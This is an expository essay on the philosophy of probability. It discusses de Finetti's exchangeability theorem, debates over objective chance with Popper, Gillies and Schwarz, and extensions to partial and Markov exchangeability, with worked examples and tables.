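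De Finetti read the formula as a way to compute forecasts. For him, the person's opinions are the prices they would quote for bets on the tosses, and θ and μ only help calculate those prices. In the 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles quotes, he calls the theorem "a bridge connecting this new approach with the old", because it gives frequentists the results they wanted without their assumption that trials are independent.

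The person quotes the same prices under either reading, so bets on the tosses cannot show which one is right.

Hintikka complained in 1970 that philosophers had written few good discussions of what the theorem means, and thought the best was R. B. Braithwaite's *On Unknown Probabilities* (1957). He also examined de Finetti's remark that "independent events with fixed but unknown probability" is a nebulous notion. Independence seemed clear enough to Hintikka, since de Finetti had elsewhere explained it as "devoid of influence on my opinion". If so, the obscurity must lie in the fixed but unknown probability.

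### The urn and the coin

In *La prévision*, de Finetti contrasts a biased coin with an urn of unknown composition. Hintikka suggests that they differ in that the share of white balls is "an objective fact which can be directly verified". Somebody can count the balls, so Mr B can price a ticket that pays if seven of the ten are white. But nobody could settle a bet that the coin's chance of heads is 0.7, because any finite run of tosses could come from a coin with that chance or from one with a chance of 0.3.

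De Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that people can verify. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, connects this restriction with coherence. If nobody can settle a bet, nobody can lose money on it, so nobody can tell coherent prices for such bets from incoherent ones. De Finetti was flexible about what counts as verifiable, and allowed some highly idealised checks. Dawid, in *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, finds the same preference for observable events in Thomas Bayes. In 1763 Bayes justified equal weights on every θ by judging every number of successes in the next n trials equally probable.

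A believer in chance can answer that people can inspect coins too, by weighing them, measuring their bend and finding their centre of gravity. But these measurements give a probability of heads only to someone who has an opinion about how a coin of that shape will fall when tossed in a certain way. Likewise, a count of seven white balls in the urn gives a probability of 0.7 only to someone who considers each ball equally likely to be drawn. The urn's composition is therefore a fact that the person's other opinions can depend on, rather than a chance. De Finetti saw no such fact behind θ for the coin.

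He can still interpret the weights in terms of observable events. In the example, the weight on θ = 0.7 equals the price of a ticket that pays 1 if more than 500 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, with an error of less than one in 10³⁰. Hintikka makes a similar point about general laws. The philosopher Ian Hacking had appealed to de Finetti in denying that it makes sense to bet on them. Hintikka replies that de Finetti's own results show what such a bet means to a subjectivist.

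### Dice, uranium and physical laws

Objective chance is most plausible for well-made dice and radioactive atoms. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies describes a die that careful tests have shown to be perfectly balanced and that has landed on each face about equally often. He also notes that anyone can use figures in a physics textbook to calculate the probability that an atom of a uranium isotope will decay within a year. To Gillies, this probability looks as objective as the isotope's mass. Frank Ramsey accepted that some probabilities are objective and concluded that there are at least two concepts of probability, whereas de Finetti held that even probabilities like these are opinions.

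Someone who sides with Ramsey can point out that laboratories all over the world measure nearly the same half-life for an isotope, whatever their staff believed beforehand. This agreement is unsurprising if the isotope's atoms all have the same chance of decaying.

Berkovitz quotes a late conversation in which an interlocutor suggests that physical laws involving probabilities are rules for arriving at reasonable probabilities rather than objective laws of nature, and de Finetti replies, "This is, more or less, my position." On this view, a half-life is a rule for pricing bets on decays. De Finetti also said that no result can refute a probabilistic theory, because it allows every possible result. Physicists may still replace a theory that forecasts badly with one that forecasts better.

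Berkovitz therefore calls de Finetti an *instrumentalist*, someone who treats probabilities as tools for dealing with uncertainty. He rejects the common complaint that de Finetti would accept any coherent opinion, because de Finetti thought people should reach their probabilities by reasoning rigorously from all the available information. This is a fair defence of de Finetti's own views, but betting arguments justify only the demand for coherence. Two careful people could still disagree about a half-life without either being wrong under de Finetti's theory.

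The statistician David Spiegelhalter defended a related view in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that numerical probabilities are constructed from judgement and are not features of the world. He wrote that probability "probably does not exist", though it is useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, objects that this turns probability into a convenient fiction. De Finetti's slogan denied only objective probabilities, and he considered coherent degrees of belief real.

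Costa is right that "probability" is ambiguous here. If it means a person's opinion, we don't need to pretend it exists. If it means an objective chance, Spiegelhalter's advice is close to what the representation theorem justifies, because anyone with an extendible exchangeable opinion can calculate as if there were an unknown chance. Costa also contrasts de Finetti with instrumentalism, whereas Berkovitz calls him an instrumentalist. They disagree less than it seems, because a person's opinions can be real and still be valuable mainly as a guide to action.

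### Why would tosses be evidence about a chance?

Believers in chance also face a difficulty. Schwarz imagines God creating a world with a coin in it. God turns a dial to set the coin's chance of heads, and then chooses the result of every toss. Any setting other than 0 or 1 is compatible with any series of results. Believers in chance therefore have to explain why someone who sees about as many heads as tails should become confident that the dial is near 1/2.

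Statisticians know how to calculate the answer, by shifting weight towards the values of θ that made the results more probable. But this method relies on two assumptions about chance:

- The tosses are independent given the chance.
- Someone who knew that the chance of heads was θ would give heads a probability of θ.

The second assumption is a version of what David Lewis called the *Principal Principle*. If chance is a separate feature of the world, it is hard to explain why knowing a chance should determine anyone's betting prices, even though the principle sounds obvious. De Finetti doesn't have to explain this, because both assumptions hold for the θ in his theorem as a result of how the theorem splits up the person's prices.

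A believer in chance can reply that every theory needs some unproved assumptions and accept the Principal Principle as one of them. That position is consistent, but it is harder to defend for coins, diseases and animal populations, where scientists routinely use probabilities without supposing that fundamental physics contains chances of that kind.

### Gillies's objection

In *Philosophical Theories of Probability* (2000), Gillies argues that exchangeability cannot take over the work of objective probability. A blog summary, *Gillies' Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014), reports that he finds de Finetti's view unacceptable. Call trials objectively independent if the result of one makes no difference to the chance of another. The argument then runs:

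1. Someone who judges trials exchangeable bases predictions on the number of successes and ignores their order.
2. If the trials are not objectively independent, such predictions can be badly wrong, even after a very long series.
3. It is therefore sensible to judge trials exchangeable only if one believes that they are objectively independent.
4. The belief in objective independence has to come first, so exchangeability cannot replace it.

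A game called "red or blue", which Popper (1996) describes in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, supports the second premise. A gambler tosses a fair coin repeatedly, winning a shilling for each head and losing one for each tail. A banker keeps the running total. After each toss the colour is red if the gambler owes money and blue otherwise, and other people can bet on the next colour.

The first two tosses can go four ways, each with probability 1/4:

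| Tosses | Balance after each toss | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | +1, +2 | Blue, blue |
| Heads, tails | +1, 0 | Blue, blue |
| Tails, heads | −1, 0 | Red, blue |
| Tails, tails | −1, −2 | Red, red |

Red followed by blue has probability 1/4, but blue followed by red is impossible. The colours are therefore not exchangeable for anyone who knows how the game works and considers the coin fair.

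The colours tend to come in long runs, because a gambler who is deeply in debt needs many extra heads to get out of it. Popper considers a game with one toss every second for a year. Over the whole year, red and blue should each have a probability close to 1/2 on a typical toss. Yet there is a probability of about 0.9 that one colour will be ahead of the other by more than two months, and a probability above 0.5 that it will be ahead by more than eight months, a split more uneven than five sixths to one sixth. The probability that the colour never changes in the last six months is about 1/2.

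Suppose a forecaster who doesn't know the rules judges the colours exchangeable and puts equal weight on every θ. The first 99 colours are red and the hundredth is blue. By the rule of succession, the forecaster gives red a probability of 100/102, about 0.98, on the next toss. But the gambler's balance must have just risen from −1 to 0, so someone who knows the rules gives red a probability of 1/2. The forecaster will therefore pay 98 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if the next toss is red, while the person who knows the rules values it at 50.

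More data can make the mistake worse. In Popper's own example, red has come up 100,000 times and blue 10 times, but the latest colour is blue. The forecaster gives blue a probability of 11/100,012 and will sell a ticket that pays 100 euros on blue for about one cent. The balance is at least zero, so the next colour will be blue with probability at least 1/2, and the ticket is worth at least 50 euros.

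Popper concludes that people may project observed frequencies only if they have good reason to think the trials independent. He regards this independence as a testable conjecture about the whole physical situation, not something they can learn by projecting frequencies. He adds that subjectivists can't state the conjecture, because they take independence to mean that past results are irrelevant to their opinions.

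### What a subjectivist can answer

The third premise is too strong. Draws without replacement are not objectively independent, nor are draws from Pólya's urn, where each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. Someone who knows exactly how these urns work still has excellent reason to judge the draws exchangeable. Believing that trials are independent with a constant chance is therefore only one good reason for the judgement.

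A subjectivist also does not have to judge every series exchangeable. Someone who judges the tosses exchangeable and knows the rules can work out their probabilities for the colours, as the table does for a fair coin, so Popper is wrong to say that red and blue have exactly the same status as heads and tails from the subjective point of view. If they are unsure whether the coin is fair, they can average the results over θ. They will then give blue followed by red a probability of zero on the first two tosses, without using any belief about objective independence. They need to know how the banker determines the colour, which anyone can check.

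The forecaster who has never heard of the rules is a harder case. If their opinion is strictly exchangeable, no evidence will ever make them notice the runs. After 50 reds followed by 50 blues, they make the same prediction as if the colours had been thoroughly mixed.

De Finetti's followers can say that a cautious person would not hold such a rigid opinion about an unfamiliar game. Suppose the forecaster puts a weight of 0.99 on the exchangeable opinion with equal weight on every θ, and 0.01 on the hypothesis that the first colour is equally likely to be red or blue and each later colour repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. Ten reds followed by ten blues have a probability of about 0.0075 under this hypothesis, but only about 0.00000026 under the exchangeable opinion. After seeing them, the forecaster gives the hypothesis a probability of more than 0.99, and gives another blue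 a probability of about 0.9, instead of the 0.5 that follows from the exchangeable opinion alone.

This reply works only for patterns the person gave some weight beforehand, and nobody can list every way the order of results might matter. If the true pattern had no weight at the start, coherent updating will never give it any, and the person will have to stop updating and form a new opinion. Popper's scientist does this openly by conjecturing independence, testing it and looking for another hypothesis if it fails. De Finetti allowed people to replace a theory that forecasts badly, but his account of coherence does not explain when they should.

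The gap is real, but it does not show that chances exist. Someone who tests for objective independence must also decide which patterns to look for, and may miss the one that matters. Gillies's objection does show that a sensible judgement of exchangeability depends on beliefs about how the trials come about. For the urns and the game, these are beliefs about balls, coins and bookkeeping, so the first two premises do not imply that a belief about chance must come first.

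### Opinions about chance as opinions about outcomes

The American philosophers Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey followed de Finetti but wanted to keep talking about chance. Suppose a doctor says there is an 80% probability that a new drug's chance of success is above one half. On de Finetti's strict view, chance does not exist, so this is at best a loose way of describing the mixing distribution μ. Skyrms takes the statement literally, because on his view having that opinion about chance is the same thing as having betting prices on recoveries for which μ puts a weight of 0.8 above one half.

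Skyrms calls this a *pragmatic reduction*. It uses degrees of belief about patients to explain what it is to have a degree of belief in the sentence "the drug has a 70% chance of success", but it doesn't translate that sentence into one about anything else. When a person thinks order matters, Skyrms and Jeffrey replace exchangeability with weaker symmetries and derive opinions about chance from those.

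This gives back to a believer in chance much of what de Finetti took away. The doctor can be unsure about the chance of recovery, learn about it from the patients' results and use that to predict later recoveries. But so far we have only described the doctor's opinions about chance, and it isn't yet clear whether a statement about chance can be true.

### True statements about chance without chances

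Schwarz develops the reduction into a *quasi-realist* theory, which aims to justify speaking of chances as real without adding them to the world. He first extends a person's opinion to cover combinations of chances and outcomes. For the bent coin, the probability that the chance is 0.7 and at least one of the first three tosses lands heads is the weight on 0.7 multiplied by the probability of a head given that value:

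0.5 × (1 − 0.3³) = 0.4865.

This matters because people often combine the two kinds of statement, and μ alone gives no probabilities to the combinations. The person's prices for the tosses already determine every number in the extended opinion.

Schwarz then gives statements about chance a truth value by evaluating them at a pair consisting of a complete history of the coin tosses and a complete list of chances. He adds the list because the history alone does not make "heads has a chance of 0.7" true or false. The list is part of how we represent beliefs and the meanings of sentences. When people say that a coin favours heads, they express more confidence in heads than in tails, and a few tails would hardly change that opinion.

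On this theory, chances do not depend on what anyone thinks. A person who extends their opinions in Schwarz's way can imagine histories in which people change their minds about radium, but has no reason to pair those histories with different chances. They will therefore reject the statement "If everyone changed their mind about radium, its half-life would change," as a physicist would. They can also admit that they may be wrong about the half-life and may never learn its true value.

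Two scientists with very different starting opinions could nonetheless see the same decays and disagree about the half-life of radium-227, one putting it at 42 years and the other at a tiny fraction of that. Most people would say that at least one of them is wrong. Schwarz suggests adding a standard for correct starting opinions, which takes the theory far from de Finetti's view and closer to that of the physicist E. T. Jaynes. As Costa explains, Jaynes held that rational people with the same information should ideally assign the same probabilities.

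The standard may also undermine the theory. In a 2025 post, Schwarz doubts that rational opinions would be exchangeable, since a rational person should notice a pattern such as strict alternation. He therefore looks for the source of the symmetry in our limited memories, which could hold the two numbers that define a beta distribution but not a probability for every possible sequence. If brains store opinions about repeated trials in a form like this, people do think in terms of chances, and those chances seem to them to be part of the world, which Schwarz calls an illusion.

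Schwarz offers no experiments to support this conjecture about the brain. The conjecture could explain why people find objective chance so natural. But storing opinions this way works well for radium and badly for the colours in Popper's game, and limited memory does not explain the difference.

### Chance as agreement

Nabil Al-Najjar and Luciano De Castro look for objectivity in what different people share. Everyone who treats the same trials as exchangeable can describe their opinion with the same set of iid assignments, one for each success rate θ. They differ only in the weights they put on these assignments or, if their preferences do not determine exact probabilities, in how they deal with their uncertainty about θ. A success rate is objective in the sense that all these people use it and would come to agree on it after enough trials.

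This explains how laboratories in Tokyo and Rome can report the same half-life even though each has access only to the decays it records. But people can agree and still forecast badly. After 99 reds and a blue, forecasters who judged the draws exchangeable and had weak starting opinions would all agree that red was almost certain to come next, and the banker could take money from all of them. Agreement is evidence of good forecasting only if the shared judgement of exchangeability was good.

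Some philosophers look to physics for a firmer basis for agreement. Their model is Poincaré's result that almost any opinion about the croupier's push makes red and black nearly equally probable, an example of the *method of arbitrary functions*. De Canson's *Beliefs about unobserved* examines the widespread belief that this method shows some scientific probabilities to be objective because of how the physical system behaves. The wheel's behaviour alone cannot make them objective. Someone certain of the exact strength of the push, or who gave weight only to pushes that end on red, would not arrive at equal probabilities. The method assumes that opinions about the push are fairly smooth, which is again a condition on opinions.

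### Explanation or shadow

Both sides agree about the mathematics and, in most cases, about the price of the next bet. They disagree about whether objective chance or the judgment of exchangeability comes first. Gillies and Popper hold that a sensible person ignores the order of a coin's tosses because the tosses have a constant chance and do not affect one another. De Finetti starts with the person ignoring the order, and holds that the "chance" comes from rewriting that person's betting prices in a convenient form.

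Pólya's urn supports de Finetti on one point. Its mixing distribution puts equal weight on every θ, although the chance of drawing white is not fixed. So θ can appear in the formula without representing a constant chance, and the theorem gives no evidence that it represents one in other cases.

The same urn is a problem for those who identify opinions about chance with μ. Imagine two sealed boxes that each show a white or black light when someone presses a switch. One contains Pólya's urn. The other contains a coin whose bias somebody picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 before sealing the box. A person who knows this assigns the same probabilities to both series of lights. After 40 whites in 50 trials, for example, they give white a probability of 41/52, or about 0.79, on the next trial of either box.

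Each box also has a button that restores its contents to their state when the box was sealed. If the person presses the button now, the urn goes back to one white and one black ball, and the probability of white drops to 1/2. The coin keeps its bias, so its probability stays at 0.79. The person had different beliefs about the two boxes all along, and μ did not reflect the difference. A follower of Skyrms can answer that pressing the button and watching the next light are observable events too, so the person's prices for bets on them do reflect it. The reduction then has to cover opinions about what would happen if someone interfered with the trials, as well as opinions about the trials themselves.

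A believer in chance will reply that chance is a lasting property of the coin, which explains both the results so far and what would happen after the button is pressed. The believer will add that chance explains why about half of a large sample of radium atoms decays within one half-life. De Finetti's follower can ask how, since a chance of one half for each atom makes that result extremely probable but not certain. If "probable" here means a degree of belief, the explanation is only that an informed person would have expected the result. If it means another chance, the believer still needs the Principal Principle to explain why anyone should have expected it.

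A follower of de Finetti also has to accept something unexplained. Radium atoms decay at the same steady rate in every laboratory, and on the strict view nothing about the atoms explains this beyond the pattern of decays itself. Someone like Gillies would see that steadiness as an enormous coincidence. De Finetti, who named Hume as his greatest philosophical inspiration, could reply that it looks like a coincidence only to someone who expected the decays to behave differently.

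## When the order of results matters

Someone who judges trials exchangeable ignores the order of the results, and the order can be the most striking thing about them. Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, asks what to expect after twenty coin tosses that land

HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT.

He thinks another head is more likely than a tail, and few people would disagree. He compares this series with

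THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT,

which also has ten heads and ten tails but gives him no reason to favour either side on the next toss. Under an exchangeable judgement, the two series have the same probability and lead to the same prediction.

### A small weight on alternation

With equal weight on every success rate θ, each total from 0 to 20 heads has probability 1/21. Ten heads can occur in 184,756 orders, so each of Schwarz's two series has a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. After either series, the rule of succession gives a probability of 11/22, or 1/2, that the next toss is heads.

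Now suppose the person keeps 99% of the weight on this opinion and puts 1% on strict alternation, half of it on a series that starts with heads. The alternating series then gets a probability of 0.005 from the pattern and only 0.00000026 from the exchangeable part. After the twenty tosses, the probability of the pattern is

0.005 / 0.00500026,

or 99.995%. The pattern becomes the better explanation well before the twentieth toss.

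| Tosses so far, all alternating from heads | Probability of the pattern | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.99997 |

A much smaller initial probability of alternation is enough. Someone who starts by giving alternation a probability of one in a million, again split between the two starting sides, gives heads a probability of 0.83 after the twenty tosses. If the initial probability is one in ten billion, alternation is still very improbable after twenty tosses, but its probability is above 99% after forty.

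None of these people judges the tosses exchangeable. Schwarz points out that if the two series of twenty are equally probable but heads is more probable after the first than after the second, then adding a head to each gives two series of 21 that are not equally probable. Exchangeability requires them to be equally probable, because both contain eleven heads.

### Why no result can shake the judgement

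The forecaster in Popper's game could never notice the runs of colour. A short proof shows that someone with an exchangeable opinion who follows their own conditional prices will never conclude that order matters, whatever the results.

Suppose a person judges N trials exchangeable and has seen the first n of them produce a particular string of results, x, to which they had given a positive probability. Let y and z be two possible strings for the remaining trials, with the same number of successes in each. The full series xy and xz then also have the same number of successes, so P(xy) = P(xz). Dividing both sides by P(x) gives

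P(y | x) = P(z | x).

The remaining trials are therefore exchangeable for this person too, whatever x was. The results can change which totals the person expects, but all orders with the same total remain equally probable.

For an exchangeable series without a fixed end, the representation theorem gives the probability that the first 2n tosses alternate, starting with heads, as the average of θⁿ(1 − θ)ⁿ. Since θ(1 − θ) is never more than 1/4, this average is at most (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Anyone with an extendible exchangeable opinion therefore gives zero probability to a coin that alternates forever, and no evidence can raise that probability above zero.

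### The same fault as independence?

De Finetti argued that people who would change a forecast because of earlier results do not judge the trials independent. By the same reasoning, people whose forecast would depend on the *order* of earlier results do not judge the trials exchangeable. For example, a statistician who calls the trials exchangeable but plots the results by date to look for a trend, and is ready to act on one, has misreported their own opinion.

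The logic is the same, but the mistake usually costs less. Moving 1% of the weight to alternation cannot change the probability of any event by more than 0.01. Before the first toss, people with and without this reservation therefore differ by at most one euro on the price of any ticket that pays 100 euros. If the tosses come out irregular, they soon agree completely, because two identical results in a row rule out strict alternation. Their prices move far apart only if the coin keeps alternating.

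Independence goes wrong on much more ordinary results, such as seventeen heads in twenty tosses of a bent coin.

In some series, anyone should expect order to matter before the first trial. A child learning to catch a ball will drop it more often at the beginning than at the end, so someone who treats the attempts as exchangeable will underestimate the child's chance of catching it in later attempts.

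De Finetti's defenders can reply that he never asked anyone to treat such attempts as exchangeable. According to Huttegger, de Finetti regarded exchangeability as a personal judgement that presupposes some knowledge of the particular case. This reply meets part of Schwarz's objection, since Schwarz asks what a rational person with no further information would believe about the tosses in a world that consists only of coin tosses. Someone who has watched a coin spin through the air on every toss knows a good deal that counts against a pattern in the results.

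Even that person would become suspicious after forty alternating tosses, so their judgement of exchangeability has to be provisional. They may have had a tiny reservation all along, in which case exchangeability was an excellent approximation to their opinion. Or they may have had no reservation and abandon the judgement when they see the results, as Popper's scientist would.

### Two coins that resemble each other

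Someone who doubts that order is irrelevant can often say where it might matter. De Finetti allowed for this in a 1937 talk in Geneva, published in 1938 and summarised by Cifarelli and Regazzini. He divided the trials into several series and called them *partially exchangeable* if rearranging the results within each series doesn't change their probability, though moving a result from one series to another may change it.

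For two coins, A and B, the person needs to know how many heads and tails each has produced. If both series can go on indefinitely, the representation theorem has a counterpart with two success rates, θ for coin A and φ for coin B. The probability of a particular set of results, with r heads and s tails from A and v heads and w tails from B, is

∫∫ θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ φᵛ(1 − φ)ʷ dμ(θ, φ).

Diaconis (2022), in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, gives the example of men and women in a study with two possible outcomes. Someone may judge the men exchangeable with one another, and the women too, without judging a man exchangeable with a woman. De Finetti showed that there is then exactly one mixing distribution μ over pairs of rates, one for men and one for women, which we can picture as points in a square.

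The shape of μ determines how much the person can learn about one coin from tossing the other. If all the weight lies on the diagonal, where θ = φ, the tosses of both coins are fully exchangeable. If the person's opinion about θ is independent of their opinion about φ, the results of one coin are irrelevant to predictions about the other. De Finetti was most interested in the cases between these extremes.

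Suppose a person gives probability one half to the two coins having the same rate of heads, and one half to their rates being unconnected. In either case, the person puts equal weight on every possible rate. Coin A lands heads eight times in ten tosses, and then coin B lands heads twice in ten.

| Opinion about the two coins | Heads on B, after A's results | Heads on B, after both coins' results |
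|---|---|---|
| Certainly the same rate | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Half the weight on each possibility | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Certainly unconnected rates | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Before coin B has produced any results, the person in the middle row uses some information from coin A to judge it. After ten tosses of each coin, this person's probability that the coins have the same rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.06, because the results are about sixteen times as probable if the rates are unconnected as they are if the rates are the same. Someone who judged all twenty tosses exchangeable could not draw this conclusion, because they would treat ten heads in twenty tosses as the same evidence however the heads were divided between the coins.

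Huttegger notes that one coin's influence on predictions about the other does not last. Given θ and φ, all the tosses are independent, so the results for coin A help predict coin B only as evidence about φ. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses of coin B, the person in the middle row gives heads on the next toss of B a probability of about 0.30, regardless of the results for coin A.

If the person thinks the coins are probably very similar, μ puts most of its weight near the diagonal but not exactly on it. *Approximate exchangeability and de Finetti priors in 2022* (Diaconis, 2023) reviews de Finetti's approach to such nearly exchangeable groups. Statisticians now handle many groups at once with *hierarchical models*. In a model of several schools, for example, the students within each school are exchangeable, and so are the schools' success rates. The forecast for one school then draws partly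 on results from the others, which statisticians call *partial pooling*.

The amount of pooling depends on how much the schools differ. Suppose the average pass rate across schools is 0.5, and eight of the first ten students at one school pass. If the schools' rates follow a beta(2, 2) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.22, the probability that the next student passes is 10/14, or 0.71. If the rates follow beta(50, 50), with a standard deviation of 0.05, the probability is 58/110, or 0.53.

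The statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected that records show wide differences between schools and between the test results of students from different backgrounds. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) replies that he was right to bring in such knowledge but wrong to take "exchangeable" to mean "identical". It adds that the choice of method depends on how much the groups differ, which is a question about the subject matter, in this case schools.

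Partial exchangeability can also handle Schwarz's alternating series, if the person chooses the right groups. The odd-numbered tosses would form one group and the even-numbered tosses another, with unconnected rates. All ten odd-numbered tosses landed heads, so the probability of heads on the twenty-first is 11/12. But the person has to choose the groups before seeing the results, and few people would think of dividing a coin's tosses this way.

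### Results that depend on the one before

Each result may depend on the previous one, as today's weather depends on yesterday's. A series is a *Markov chain* if the probability of the next result depends only on the current one. For heads and tails, such a chain has two rates, the probability θ of heads after a head and the probability φ of heads after a tail. This is like tossing coin A after every head and coin B after every tail.

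*De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) defines the corresponding symmetry, *Markov exchangeability*. It requires two series to have the same probability if they have the same first result and the same *transition counts*, which record how often each result is immediately followed by each possible result.

Take the series of five tosses that start with heads and contain three heads in all. There are six of them.

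| Series | Head to head | Head to tail | Tail to head | Tail to tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHHTT | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| HHTHT | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| HTHHT | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| HHTTH | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTTHH | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTHTH | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Six sequences of five coin tosses start with heads and contain three heads and two tails. Exchangeability requires all six to have the same probability. Markov exchangeability requires only that HHTHT be as probable as HTHHT, and HHTTH as probable as HTTHH. It lets a person make HTHTH as probable as they like compared with the other five.

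This changes the forecast for Schwarz's example. Suppose a person gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and puts equal weight on every pair of rates θ and φ. In the alternating series, nine tails were followed by another toss, and all nine of those tosses landed heads. The last toss was a tail, so the person applies the rule of succession to those nine cases and gives heads a probability of 10/11 on the next toss.

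| Opinion | Probability of the alternating series | Heads next | Probability of the irregular series | Heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable, equal weight on every θ | 1 in 3.9 million | 0.50 | 1 in 3.9 million | 0.50 |
| The same, with 1% moved to strict alternation | 1 in 200 | 0.99997 | 1 in 3.9 million | 0.50 |
| Markov exchangeable, equal weight on every θ and φ | 1 in 220 | 0.91 | 1 in 3.9 million | 0.64 |

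The last figure shows a disadvantage of the wider opinion. In the irregular series, heads happened to follow a tail six times out of nine, and the person who allows for dependence treats this as evidence of dependence. The person with the exchangeable opinion ignores it, which is better if the coin is ordinary.

Diaconis and Freedman proved that a *recurrent* series, one whose first result is certain to come back infinitely often, is Markov exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. The equivalence can fail without recurrence. Suppose somebody is certain that a new light bulb will work for exactly 100 days and never again. No other series has the same first result and the same transition counts, so this opinion is trivially Markov exchangeable. But it is not a mixture of Markov chains, because a chain in which a working day can be followed by a failure also allows the bulb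 to fail on the second day.

De Finetti had suggested a different route to this result, which was to list the *successors* of each state, in order. For coin tosses, one list holds all the results that came straight after a head, and the other holds those that came straight after a tail. If the person judges these lists partially exchangeable, each list behaves like the tosses of one coin. In *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*, Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002) proved his conjecture that, for a given starting state, the lists are partially exchangeable exactly when the person's opinion is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains.

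In a short series, rearranging a list of successors can change the transition counts. In HHTHT, the successors of heads are H, T, T, and tails has one successor, H. Changing the first list to T, H, T gives HTHHT, which has the same transition counts. Changing it to T, T, H gives only HTHT, because the second tail has no successor and so the last H on the list is never reached. Fortini and colleagues show that rearranging a list always preserves the transition counts if its last entry stays in place. They also show that partial exchangeability of the lists is stronger than Markov exchangeability, and that the two coincide when the series is recurrent.

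As with ordinary exchangeability, the theorem holds approximately for part of a long finite series. *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (Zaman, 1986) proves this for *stationary* series, in which a stretch of results has the same probability wherever it begins.

Markov exchangeability also misses some patterns. Suppose a coin repeats the pattern HHT seven times and then lands heads again. Anyone who has spotted the pattern expects another head. But a head and a tail have each followed a head seven times, so the person who puts equal weight on every θ and φ gives heads a probability of 1/2. More repetitions would not help, because Markov exchangeability survives every result, by the same proof as for exchangeability but with transition counts in place of totals. The person could adopt a symmetry that takes the last two results into account, but would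 then miss some patterns that depend on the last three.

### Setting the patterns apart

Schwarz concludes that a rational opinion should have none of these symmetries. He thinks someone who knows nothing about a series should divide their belief among the possibilities that it comes from a stable chance process, that it follows a fixed pattern, and that each result depends on the one before.

The opinion with 1% on alternation is still Markov exchangeable, because alternation is a Markov chain with θ = 0 and φ = 1. If we add some weight on the repeated pattern HHT, the opinion is no longer Markov exchangeable, because HHTHHT becomes more probable than HHHTHT even though both have the same first result and the same transition counts.

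Schwarz suggests that de Finetti's followers could preserve the symmetry by treating patterned series separately. A person lists a finite number of these series, such as the two alternating ones and the repetition of HHT, and gives each some weight. Assuming the series is not on the list, the person's opinion may still be a mixture of iid assignments. Schwarz worries that this opinion is not quite exchangeable, since it excludes the patterned series but not their rearrangements. For endless series, the worry is mostly unnecessary. A mixture of iid assignments already gives an endless alternation of heads and tails a probability of zero, so excluding it does not change any other probability. The exceptions are the series of all heads and all tails, which can have positive probability under such a mixture.

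The person can add Markov chains to the possibilities, but must then give the iid assignments a separate positive weight. The iid assignments are the chains with θ = φ, which form the diagonal of the square. If the person spreads their weight evenly over the whole square, the diagonal gets zero weight, and the person is certain from the start that each toss depends on the last.

On this proposal, people first consider the patterns they can think of, then use exchangeability for what is left. That seems a fair description of how a careful person treats a coin. The proposal's weakness is that any finite list of patterns leaves some out.

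In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a *universal prior* that gives some probability to every pattern a computer could produce, and more to a series that a shorter program can print. A program for "print HT ten times" is very short, while a program for Schwarz's irregular series may have to spell out every toss, so the alternating series is far more probable. Schwarz notes that two series of the same length almost never have the same probability under this prior, which leaves hardly any of the symmetry that a theorem like de Finetti's requires.

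Someone using Solomonoff's prior could still learn the bias of an ordinary coin, because the prior is in effect a mixture that includes the rule of succession. Learning from frequencies therefore doesn't require exchangeability. But the probabilities depend on the programming language, so two people can follow Solomonoff and disagree. No computer can calculate the probabilities exactly, so nobody could quote betting prices from this prior.

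### Symmetry as a way to save memory

Schwarz also suggests that the symmetry comes from people's limited memories, since nobody can hold such an ideal opinion. For fifty tosses, each kind of symmetry greatly reduces how many numbers a person has to store and revise.

| Opinion about fifty tosses | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,125,899,906,842,623 |
| Markov exchangeable | 2,451 |
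| Partially exchangeable, two groups of 25 | 675 |
| Exchangeable | 50 |
| Exchangeable, with a beta distribution | 2 |
| iid | 1 |

Schwarz thinks people with limited minds can hardly avoid having some symmetries of this sort, whether or not an ideally rational person would have them.

The table also shows that a shortage of memory alone cannot explain why people would judge tosses exchangeable. If saving memory were all that mattered, they would judge tosses independent, since they would then store one number and never update it. Storing the two numbers of a beta distribution lets a person learn a frequency, so the explanation must also assume that people want to learn. A shortage of memory also does not favour exchangeability over every kind of pattern, because someone who expects strict alternation only has to remember the last toss.

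De Castro and Al-Najjar also describe the parameters of a statistical model as a way of compressing information, but they treat the judgement that trials are similar as subjective, so people may differ on it. Compression depends on that judgement, because a person who keeps only the numbers of heads and tails loses nothing if the order was irrelevant, but if it mattered, they have discarded the record that would have shown this.
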